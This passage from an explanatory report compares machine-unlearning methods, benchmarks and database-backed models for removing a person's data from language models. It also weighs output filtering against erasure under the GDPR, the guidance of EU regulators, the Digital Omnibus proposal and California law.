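Most research on language models therefore looks for a cheaper way to adjust the existing weights. The usual approach trains the model a little more, with two aims at once:

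minimise a × (forget loss on F) + b × (prediction loss on data to keep)

Prediction loss is low when a model predicts a text well. In the oldest method, gradient ascent, the forget loss is the negative of the prediction loss on F. Minimising the total then makes the model worse at predicting Weber's article while keeping it good at predicting everything else. The numbers a and b set the balance between these two effects.

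Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, since a model can always get worse at predicting a text. Because the model uses the same weights for other texts, continuing can also damage its performance on those. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) reduces the pressure on each example as the model becomes less likely to produce it. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) reviews tests of NPO in which giving more weight to the data to keep at first improved both forgetting and general performance, but beyond a certain point made forgetting worse. Other methods train the model to answer "I don't know" or scramble its internal response to the unwanted text. None of these methods guarantees that the result resembles a retrained model.

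Editing is more targeted. Researchers find the weights that most affect one association, such as the link between a person and a birthplace, and change them directly. An edit that gave Weber a different past would make the product state something false about him, so it is safer to have the model express uncertainty. Removing a whole person this way is harder. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) reports that separate edits for several prompts about the same person are inconsistent with one another. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) describes a similar weakness in other methods, many of which remove the listed examples but not the model's broader knowledge of the person.

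| Method | Cost of a request | Guarantee | Typical damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | A whole training run, which many requests can share | Exact for the documents left out | Very little |
| Replay from a saved copy | Half a run for one random document, nearly all of it for many | Exact, if the developer kept full logs | Very little |
| Training in separate parts | The parts that contain the person | Exact for the documents left out | A weaker model from the start |
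| Approximate unlearning | A short round of extra training | Usually none | Loss of related facts and general ability |
| Editing one fact | A small change to some weights | None | Inconsistent answers in other wordings |

### Invented authors and famous people

The ideal test of an unlearning method is to compare its result with a model retrained without the person's data, but for an ordinary model that requires the retraining the method is meant to avoid. TOFU, a 2024 benchmark, makes the comparison practical by using 200 invented authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers give a model a short round of extra training on all the authors, then try to remove some of them. For comparison, they train another copy without those authors, which takes little compute.

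TOFU's main score compares how the two models rate true and false answers. If their ratings have the same distribution, the removal looks successful. A second score, model utility, measures how well the model still answers questions about the remaining authors, real authors and the world in general. Yoon and colleagues complain that several later studies dropped the comparison with the retrained model and only checked whether the answers had disappeared.

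RWKU, also from 2024, uses 200 famous real people whom models learned about in their original training. Its prompts include fill-in-the-blank sentences and adversarial questions. This setup is closer to a real removal request, but there is no retrained model to compare with, so Yoon and colleagues regard RWKU as a test of how well a method suppresses knowledge. Its subjects are also the people with the weakest claim to removal. Methods that work on them may not work on someone like Weber, since Xu and colleagues find that success depends partly on how prominent a fact is.

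*Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (Belieni, Erthal and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent results, from versions of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. The first request was to remove two TOFU authors from the larger model. NPO handled this single small request well, reducing the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0.97 to 0.36 while utility fell only from 0.667 to 0.658.

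Training the model to say "I don't know" cut the overlap further, to 0.06, but apparently left more information about the authors in the model than NPO did. The researchers also measured what share of the words in each correct answer the model could predict when given the words before them. It predicted 76% after refusal training and 60% after NPO, compared with 99% originally. A model that had never seen the authors could still predict some words from grammar alone, so neither percentage has to reach zero.

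The ranking of methods also depends on what researchers measure. In the 2025 project OpenUnlearning, which Xu and colleagues discuss, SimNPO, a method related to NPO, scored higher than a scrambling method on a combined measure of forgetting, privacy and utility. The scrambling method had removed more but damaged the model. When privacy was left out of the score, a third method ranked first.

### When requests keep coming

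A company that takes removal requests through a form needs a method that works thousands of times. MUSE, a benchmark built from books and news articles, was an early test of this. It examines memorisation, privacy and general performance, as well as how well methods work with larger forget sets and with several removals in a row. It tracks the model's utility across those removals, but Xu and colleagues note that it doesn't check whether material removed earlier is still gone.

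*SoK* (2025), a review of the field, reports that models often lose much more than 3% of their utility with each request. Even a 3% loss per request would leave a model with 54% of its utility after 20 requests and about 5% after 100. Google receives several hundred delisting requests every day.

Removal requests that cover similar material do extra damage to a model. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) found that removing sets of data in sequence hurts a model more than removing each set from a fresh copy. Suppose two defendants in the same trial both ask for removal. The first removal weakens much of what the model learned about the trial, so if the company repeats the procedure at full strength for the second defendant, it weakens more than it needs to. Real requests will often overlap this way because people appear in the same articles.

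Belieni and colleagues tried to stop one request from interfering with another. Each layer of a model multiplies an input, x, by a table of weights, W. Suppose x is an input that the layer received while the company was removing Weber's article. If a later change to the weights, ΔW, satisfies

ΔW x = 0

then (W + ΔW)x = Wx, and the layer still treats that input as it did after Weber's request. Their method, COP, stores the main directions of such inputs and subtracts those directions from every later change. If a layer had two inputs and the stored direction was (1, 0), a planned change of (3, 4) would become (0, 4). The company doesn't have to keep the article itself.

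They removed ten invented authors in five rounds, and separately removed 20 famous people in five rounds. The final results for the 3-billion-parameter model were:

| Method | Invented authors: overlap | Invented authors: utility | Famous people: overlap | Famous people: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 0.93 | 0.667 | 0.72 | 0.497 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.07 | 0.224 | 0.02 | 0.366 |
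| Gradient ascent with COP | 0.38 | 0.566 | 0.15 | 0.485 |
| NPO | 0.21 | 0.456 | 0.12 | 0.603 |
| NPO with COP | 0.33 | 0.571 | 0.04 | 0.605 |
| SimNPO | 0.36 | 0.554 | 0.13 | 0.620 |
| SimNPO with COP | 0.38 | 0.600 | 0.15 | 0.720 |
| Refusal training | 0.03 | 0.056 | 0.03 | 0.559 |
| Refusal training with COP | 0.04 | 0.477 | 0.04 | 0.569 |

Gradient ascent and refusal training seem to have made the models forget the authors almost completely, but the models also lost most of their other abilities. SimNPO with COP kept 90% of the original utility, though its answers still overlapped noticeably with the correct ones. The utility figures for famous people look inflated. Some exceed the original, and the researchers had trained the models on facts about the 180 people they were meant to remember, then tested them partly on those same facts.

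Two earlier methods for repeated requests did badly. One kept its utility on the invented authors but still predicted 91% of the words in their answers. It also lost most of its utility when removing famous people. The other, from *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, fell to a utility of 0.040 on the invented authors.

COP also has a limit, because each round uses up directions that later rounds can't change. The researchers allowed up to 256 directions per layer in each round, so 12 rounds could use up every direction in a layer with 3,072 inputs. A company could delay this by removing thousands of people in one round or by storing fewer directions, but storing fewer gives earlier removals less protection. The researchers tested five rounds on small models with one random starting point, which doesn't show what would happen to a commercial product after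 a year of requests.

Saving up requests and processing them together would help limit the damage that accumulates from repeated removals. *ICCU* (2026) assumes that companies will process requests in periodic rounds, and adds that the result shouldn't depend on the order in which people ask. *SoK* mentions going back to the original model each time and removing everyone at once. That avoids the accumulated damage, but the company would have to keep all the data that people had asked it to remove.

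### Facts that come back

Knowledge that a model seems to have lost can often be recovered. Yoon and colleagues review many cases in which a method passed its original test but failed when other researchers changed the conditions. One possible explanation, from *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026), is that a model can stop giving an answer while keeping an internal trace of the person. Belieni and colleagues didn't run recovery tests, and they warn against relying on COP alone to comply with the law.

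Abdullah X removed 400 of TOFU's 4,000 examples from a Llama model's training by exact replay, and the model's ratings of true and false answers barely changed. A regulator who looked only at those ratings might make the opposite mistake and conclude that nothing had happened. But X hadn't measured how much the model had learned about the authors in those examples, so there may have been little to remove.

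An auditor can't prove from the weights alone that a model was never trained on a document, since a different training run could have produced the same weights. X argues that the auditor should instead check which data the company left out, where it restarted training, and whether the logs match the result. A person like Weber would therefore have to rely on the company's records even if the removal was honest.

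### The case against relying on unlearning

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues argue that people expect unlearning both to remove the influence of certain data from a model and to suppress certain outputs. Achieving one does not guarantee the other. Even after a model stops stating Weber's conviction, it may still contain that information, and a model trained without the article may still infer the conviction.

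They illustrate the second problem with CommonCanvas, an image generator. Its developers trained it only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, so the training data excluded unlicensed images of Mickey Mouse. The model can still generate pictures of him because some of the licensed photographs included him, such as those people took at Disney World. Similarly, an obituary of a relative or a list of a club's officers can reveal something about a person whose own data the developer removed.

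They note that a model could produce someone's phone number even after the developer had deleted every copy, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. But the chance of guessing the right ten digits for the right person is tiny. Their example about health is more worrying. A user tells the model a person's age and address, and the model infers an illness from what it learned about similar people, which no forget set for that person would prevent.

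They also warn about side effects, and they don't expect the technology to improve much soon. They advise deciding first whether a particular law or complaint calls for removal or suppression, then judging companies by whether they made a reasonable effort. They suspect that people often care mainly about outputs. That fits Weber, whose problem is what a new client reads, but not someone who objects to a company training on their private messages at all, since filtering outputs wouldn't stop the company from using them.

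Removal can be made more durable. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) took a model that had gone through unlearning and used its outputs to train a new model from random weights. The lost ability was much harder to restore in the new model than in the old one. This helps with traces hidden in the old model's weights, but the company has to train another model, and facts that the old model still states may pass to the new one.

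### Keeping facts in a database

Bogen and colleagues start from the fact that nobody can delete a piece of information from a model as they would from a database. The best response to this problem is to change how the model learns. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) describes models that keep most facts in a database, where a developer can delete them.

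*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version. Software first marks the facts in the training text, such as the year in "Weber was convicted in 2012". The training procedure doesn't reward the model for predicting the marked words, so it does little to make the model memorise them. The model learns instead to produce a special marker wherever a fact belongs. The system then finds the closest match in the database and inserts it into the text. Each database entry links to its source document, so a company could find every entry that came from a particular newspaper article. The link plays nearly the same role as the web address in a delisting request.

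These models have only 135 million or 360 million parameters, but the larger one answered short factual questions about as well as GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model. The largest database held about 2.2 billion facts.

In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, Raeesi and Roed (2026) tested whether deletion works in a model of the earlier design. They asked each question three times: with the full database, after deleting the fact and every equivalent entry, and after deletion with the database switched off. The last condition shows what the weights contain. In 12,228 tests, the model gave the deleted answer about 13 times (0.11%).

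With the database switched on, the model still gave more of the deleted answers. On the original database, it answered about 46% of questions correctly before deletion and about 1% afterward. The researchers also built databases full of near-duplicates, in which an entry about the American "seat of government" might still lead to Washington after they had deleted the entry about the capital. With these databases, the model still gave 13.6% of the deleted answers.

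These results show that a developer can keep particular facts out of the weights and later delete them without harming the rest of the model, which answers half of the argument by Bogen and colleagues. The other half still holds, because a system can rebuild a deleted fact from related ones. If Weber's entry were deleted, the entries about the club's unnamed bookkeeper would remain. The audit covered countries, politicians and sports, but not private people with common names. The design also doesn't help with models that learned their facts in the ordinary way. A company would have to replace those models.

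### Blocking and removal compared

| | Blocking an output | Approximate unlearning | Retraining without the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Almost immediate once the company decides | Slower, since each change needs new tests | Usually the next model |
| Reversing a mistake | Easy | Hard to do for one person | Requires more training, or retrieval |
| Effect on namesakes | Severe with a name filter, smaller with a classifier | Uncertain | Small, if the company picks the right documents |
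| Open-weight copies | None | Covers copies released afterward, but may not last | Covers copies released afterward |
| Verification | Anyone can test the product, but only by sampling | Tests can miss what remains | An auditor can check the training records |

Blocking is much faster than removing a person from the weights. *CURaTE* (2026) is described as unlearning, but it leaves the weights unchanged and refuses questions that resemble a stored request. It handles new requests in real time with almost no extra work. A home address that a stalker could use tonight needs this kind of response, whatever the company does to its next model.

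Blocks are also easier to lift. If Weber's circumstances changed, the company could restore the information the same day. To reverse unlearning, it could return to an older copy of the model, but that would also restore information about everyone it had removed since. Permanent removal therefore suits details that will probably never matter to the public, such as an old phone number, better than it suits convictions.

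Removal could in principle harm namesakes less, since Weber's article isn't about the other Martin Webers. In practice, approximate unlearning changes weights that the model may also use for them. Belieni and colleagues checked general knowledge and facts about other people, but they didn't report results for people who share a name. A company that used these methods would need to test how they affect namesakes.

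Only removal can help with open-weight models, and the developer has to do it before release. Releasing a corrected version creates a new risk, because Xu and colleagues report that comparing two versions of a model can reveal what the developer removed.

Weber can partly test a block himself by questioning the chatbot. If the company says it has removed the article from the weights, he learns less from the same questions, because a model that doesn't mention the conviction may still contain it, and a model retrained without the article may infer it. He would need an auditor with access to the training records, and the auditor would need to know that the company had found every copy of the article.

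## Whether the law accepts blocking in place of erasure

The CJEU told Google to remove links to two newspaper pages from the results for Costeja's name. Blocking was the remedy, so Google did not have to choose between blocking his data and erasing it. Google could keep both pages in its index, and had reason to, since it could still show them to someone who searched for the auction.

European law has therefore let search engines keep information that they must not show in a name search. A chatbot company can cite this to defend its filters, but the comparison weakens as a block gets broader. If OpenAI keeps a private person's home address out of every answer, it has no further use for the address. Its only reason to leave the address in the model's weights is that removing it is difficult.

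The GDPR may not accept that reason. But if the weights contain no personal data, the company has nothing to erase.

### Do weights contain personal data?

Hamburg's data protection authority, the HmbBfDI, says that language models do not store personal data. Its discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), starts from how a model breaks text into tokens. The name Mia Müller becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". In training, the model learns that "ller" often follows "Mü", which the authority considers a pattern in the German language and not information about anyone called Müller.

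The CJEU has treated some coded data as personal, including IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers. The HmbBfDI replies that each of these points to a particular person or to something that belongs to them, while a token does not. Researchers have extracted training text from models, but the authority notes that such attacks take expertise and money, that checking the results requires access to the training data, and that German law may prohibit them. Under CJEU case law, a means of identification counts only if it is legal and doesn't take disproportionate effort. The authority therefore doubts that these attacks prove anything about the legal status of the weights. Denmark's authority had reached a similar conclusion in 2023, when it compared a model to a statistical report.

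The argument about tokens would also wrongly imply that a newspaper article about Mia Müller contains no information about her, because none of its letters does individually. And a user who asks a chatbot for a politician's birthday is not carrying out an attack.

Ireland's authority asked the EDPB to settle the matter because national authorities had no common position. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the EDPB said the answer depends on the model. It found that personal data from the training text may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that how a model stores information doesn't matter if someone can get it out. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract those data directly or obtain them through queries, even by accident. Authorities have to consider every means that the company or anyone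 else is reasonably likely to use.

A filter helps more with the second condition than with the first. It may stop users from obtaining Martin Weber's old conviction, but OpenAI can still query the model without the filter. A company will therefore struggle to show that a model is anonymous based on its filters alone.

Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025), in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, argue that some models are themselves personal data. They point out that a JPEG file showing an identifiable person is personal data, even though nobody can recognise a face from its bytes. They compare training to compressing a file, which reduces its size but keeps the essential details. On their view, anyone who stores, shares or fine-tunes such a model is processing personal data. A university that downloads an open-weight model could then have to answer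 requests from people it has had no dealings with.

A fact may be impossible to erase from a model even when someone has a right to have it erased. After Nolte and colleagues edited a small model's knowledge of who the US president was, the model gave the new answer to their test prompt but the old answer to a related one.

For Weber, the disagreement determines what he can ask for:

| Position | Do the weights contain personal data? | What Weber could demand |
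|---|---|---|
| HmbBfDI | No | Access, correction or erasure for the chatbot's inputs and outputs only |
| EDPB | Yes, unless extraction is very unlikely | Erasure from the model too, if someone could get the conviction out of it |
| Nolte and colleagues | Yes, in some models | Access, correction and erasure inside the model |

The HmbBfDI's position is the most favourable to blocking, since Weber can ask for nothing more if a filter works. He still has rights over the chatbot's output. In the authority's example, a person who types their name into a chatbot and gets false information can demand a correction from whoever runs the chatbot, even though they have no claim against the model. Weber could do the same if ChatGPT invented a second conviction for him.

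Under the EDPB's position, someone has to test the model before anyone knows what Weber can demand. The EDPB suggests that companies let people report memorised data and explain how to reproduce the answer, so that the company can look for a suitable unlearning technique. It also suggests that companies wait between collecting a dataset and training on it, so that people can object while deletion is still simple. These optional safeguards can help a company justify its use of personal data, but they don't replace its legal duties.

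### Retraining first, filters second

The French regulator, the CNIL, has given the most practical answer. In its January 2026 guidance, it accepts that large language models trained on public sources generally contain personal data, especially about public figures. People therefore have rights over the model as well as the training data. A company should tell requesters whether it is changing the model or the training data.

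The CNIL ranks retraining as the most effective remedy, since it corrects or erases the data in the model itself. The company can retrain periodically to handle many requests together, instead of retraining for each one. If the next training run falls after the GDPR's deadline for answering a request, the company can use a filter in the meantime. Once the model is retrained, the company should supply the new version to its users, if necessary with a contract that requires them to stop using the old one.

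If retraining would be disproportionate, a filter alone can be enough, provided the company shows that it is effective and robust. The CNIL takes "robust" to mean that nobody can circumvent the filter. Few filters for generated text could meet that standard, because a question can be worded in so many ways. Regulators will probably have to tolerate some failures, since they would otherwise have to require the retraining they had just found disproportionate.

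To decide what is proportionate, the CNIL weighs the sensitivity of the data and the harm disclosure could do against the burden of complying, including computing costs, staff costs and environmental impact. In one of its two examples, a language model trained on many public sources gives users correct information about the offices certain public figures hold, and one of those figures asks to be erased from it. The company may in principle refuse because retraining is very expensive. In the other, an insurance model trained on real claims reveals how much money a claimant received. The company must offer a solution even though the claimant hadn't objected to the use of the data in training.

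In the public figure's case, the cost of retraining and the public's interest in knowing who holds an office are both reasons not to retrain the model. The public's interest is also a reason not to filter the information, but the cost hardly is. If the same person asked the company to remove information about a private illness, the cost might excuse it from retraining immediately, but it should still block the information.

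If Weber's request succeeds, it would probably lead to both remedies. One old conviction wouldn't justify a special training run, but OpenAI could leave the article out of the data for its next model and use a filter until then.

The CNIL doesn't regard its ranking as permanent. It warns companies that if unlearning improves, they may have to grant requests they can now refuse. It also doesn't require them to keep training data, or details that identify people in it, just to answer requests. This follows from the principle that companies should hold no more personal data than they need. An awkward result is that a company that has deleted its dataset can more easily argue that it can offer only a filter.

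### Hidden is not deleted

The Austrian organisation noyb rejects blocking as a compromise in place of erasure. In the case of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT falsely called a murderer, it argued that an AI company cannot hide false information from users while continuing to process it internally.

The wording of the GDPR gives noyb considerable support. Storing data counts as processing, and a company that loses a dispute over an objection must stop processing the data. Article 17 lists exceptions to the duty to erase, such as freedom of expression and legal claims, but none for the expense or effort of erasing. Lawmakers did consider effort in Article 19, which excuses a company from telling every recipient about an erasure if this would be disproportionately difficult.

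Article 18 of the GDPR provides a form of blocking, the right to have the use of one's data suspended. This is mostly a temporary measure, or one that the person chooses over erasure. A company cannot choose it under Article 18 just because erasure is difficult.

The CNIL replies that erasure usually follows from a successful objection, and that an objection already involves weighing the person's interests against the company's compelling grounds. Cost can be considered at that stage. This argument works reasonably well if the company trained its model lawfully and someone objects afterwards, but less well if the company had no right to use the data, because unlawful processing is a separate ground for erasure that involves no such weighing.

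noyb's position also has a practical advantage. Data that remain in the weights can reappear if a filter fails or an engineer removes it by mistake, or if someone steals the weights. But a regulator who adopted it strictly might have to order a company to retrain a whole model over one person's birthday. The Holmen complaint, which is still pending, could force a regulator to choose between these readings.

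### Sensitive data that nobody meant to collect

Companies that train models on web pages collect information about people's health, religion and sex lives whether or not they mean to. In *GC and Others*, the CJEU let search engines wait for a delisting request before applying the general ban on processing such data.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), published in draft in July 2026, suggest that the same reasoning may apply to AI companies that collect sensitive data only incidentally and take measures against collecting and spreading it. The company must examine each case separately. According to Malcolm Dowden of the law firm Pinsent Masons, one condition is that the company's processing resembles a search engine's in relevant respects.

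Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) disputes the resemblance between delisting and output filtering. It reads the CJEU as giving search engines some flexibility because they can always undo the harm. An output filter, it argues, leaves the data in the model's weights, so a regulator who credits a company for one rewards its effort rather than any real reduction in the effect on people.

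This criticism goes too far, because Google leaves a delisted page in its index, and Weber worries mainly about what a new client will read, which a good filter does change. The stronger objection is that filters are less dependable than delisting. The criticism is correct for open-weight models, which anyone can run without the filter.

### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission wants to add a similar compromise to the GDPR. In November 2025, it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes meant to simplify EU digital law. The part that amends the AI Act took effect in July 2026, but the GDPR amendments are still a proposal.

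The proposal would add an exception to the ban on processing sensitive data, for data that remain in AI training sets or models although the company doesn't need them. Under a new Article 9(5), the company would first have to try to avoid collecting such data. If it found some in a dataset or model, it would have to remove them. If removal would take disproportionate effort, it would instead have to protect the data from being used to produce outputs and from reaching third parties. A recital in the Council of the EU's February 2026 draft, *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII*, mentions the main case in which this would apply, which is when a company would have to re-engineer the model to remove memorised data.

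This would be an explicit legal basis for blocking in place of erasure, but it wouldn't cover Weber, because the GDPR deals with criminal convictions in Article 10, separately from the sensitive data in Article 9. He would still have to rely on his rights to object and to erasure. OpenAI could argue that a filter good enough for someone's medical history must also be good enough for a conviction. Weber could answer that lawmakers could have included convictions but didn't.

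The member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, narrowed the exception in 2026. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* (2026) describes the changes as of mid-2026. The exception would cover only data that a company had collected incidentally, and the company could skip erasure only if it was impossible or manifestly disproportionate. The company would also have to check its safeguards regularly and document the results. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* adds that one draft excluded data from users' prompts. This distinction makes sense because a company can more easily avoid training on its own users' chats than filter personal data out of text from the whole web.

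### What the member states agreed in October

The Council adopted its negotiating position on October 21, 2026 (press release, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The text, document ST 14756/26, keeps the choice between removal and blocking. According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), a company that finds incidental sensitive data must delete them or, if deletion is not technically possible, keep them out of outputs and away from third parties.

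Much will depend on how difficult removal must be before a company may block instead. "Technically impossible" is a stricter test than the Commission's "disproportionate effort", though a journalist's summary may not match the legal wording. Retraining a large model to remove one person's diagnosis would probably count as disproportionate, but it isn't impossible, particularly if the company is about to train a new model anyway.

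White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council also kept the GDPR's definition of personal data. The Commission had wanted to specify that information isn't personal for a company that can't reasonably identify the person behind it. AI companies might have used that change to argue that their weights contain no personal data. Without it, they still have to pass the EDPB's test.

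The member states offer a weaker right to object than the Commission did. The Commission's Article 88c would have confirmed that companies can develop and run AI on the basis of their legitimate interests, with safeguards including an unconditional right to object. By the middle of the year, the Council had apparently dropped the article. It returned in October as Article 88bis, which refers instead to the existing, conditional right in Article 21.

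Cornelißen reports that this right would apply to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis. It now covers only processing based on legitimate interests or a public task. noyb considers the reference worthless because the right applies anyway. noyb is probably correct for most requests about chatbots, since AI companies usually rely on legitimate interests.

An unconditional right to object would have spared people like Weber from having to explain why they were objecting. It would have helped most before training, when a company can still delete an article from the dataset. The right becomes largely theoretical after training, as ztfr.eu points out.

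noyb's larger complaint is that Article 88bis would let AI companies' profits override people's rights almost automatically. Its founder, Max Schrems, calls this "digital expropriation". Cornelißen reads the text differently and expects companies to go on weighing their interests against those of the people concerned, because the legal basis itself requires it. If noyb is right, a requester would start at a disadvantage that doesn't exist today.

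None of this is law yet. According to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council and the Commission will begin only after that. In early October, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Stroebele Romero, 2026) described the camps in Parliament as still far apart. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Until a final text takes effect, a company that blocks sensitive data without removing them has to defend that choice under the current GDPR.

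### California's definition

California has partly settled a question that divides European authorities, which is whether a language model itself can contain personal information. Assembly Bill 1008, a 2024 law that took effect in January 2025, amended the California Consumer Privacy Act to specify that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems that are "capable of outputting personal information". A company in California therefore can't rely on the HmbBfDI's argument that a model stores only relationships between tokens.

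The California law's wording resembles the EDPB's test, because both depend on what information someone can extract. But the law refers to AI systems, which include the filters around a model. A company could argue that its system is no longer capable of outputting a fact once a filter blocks it. A requester could reply that a system that reveals the fact in one answer out of a thousand is still capable of outputting it. It is unclear from the definition which of them is right, or whether the company has to change the weights.

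The law would also do little for a Californian in Weber's position. The act's right to deletion covers information that a business collected from the person, and excludes much information that is lawfully available to the public. A newspaper report of a conviction is not covered, because it was not collected from the person and is publicly available. Someone whose private chats a company used for training has a much better claim, and a filter would be a poor substitute for deletion, since they may not want the company to have the information at all.
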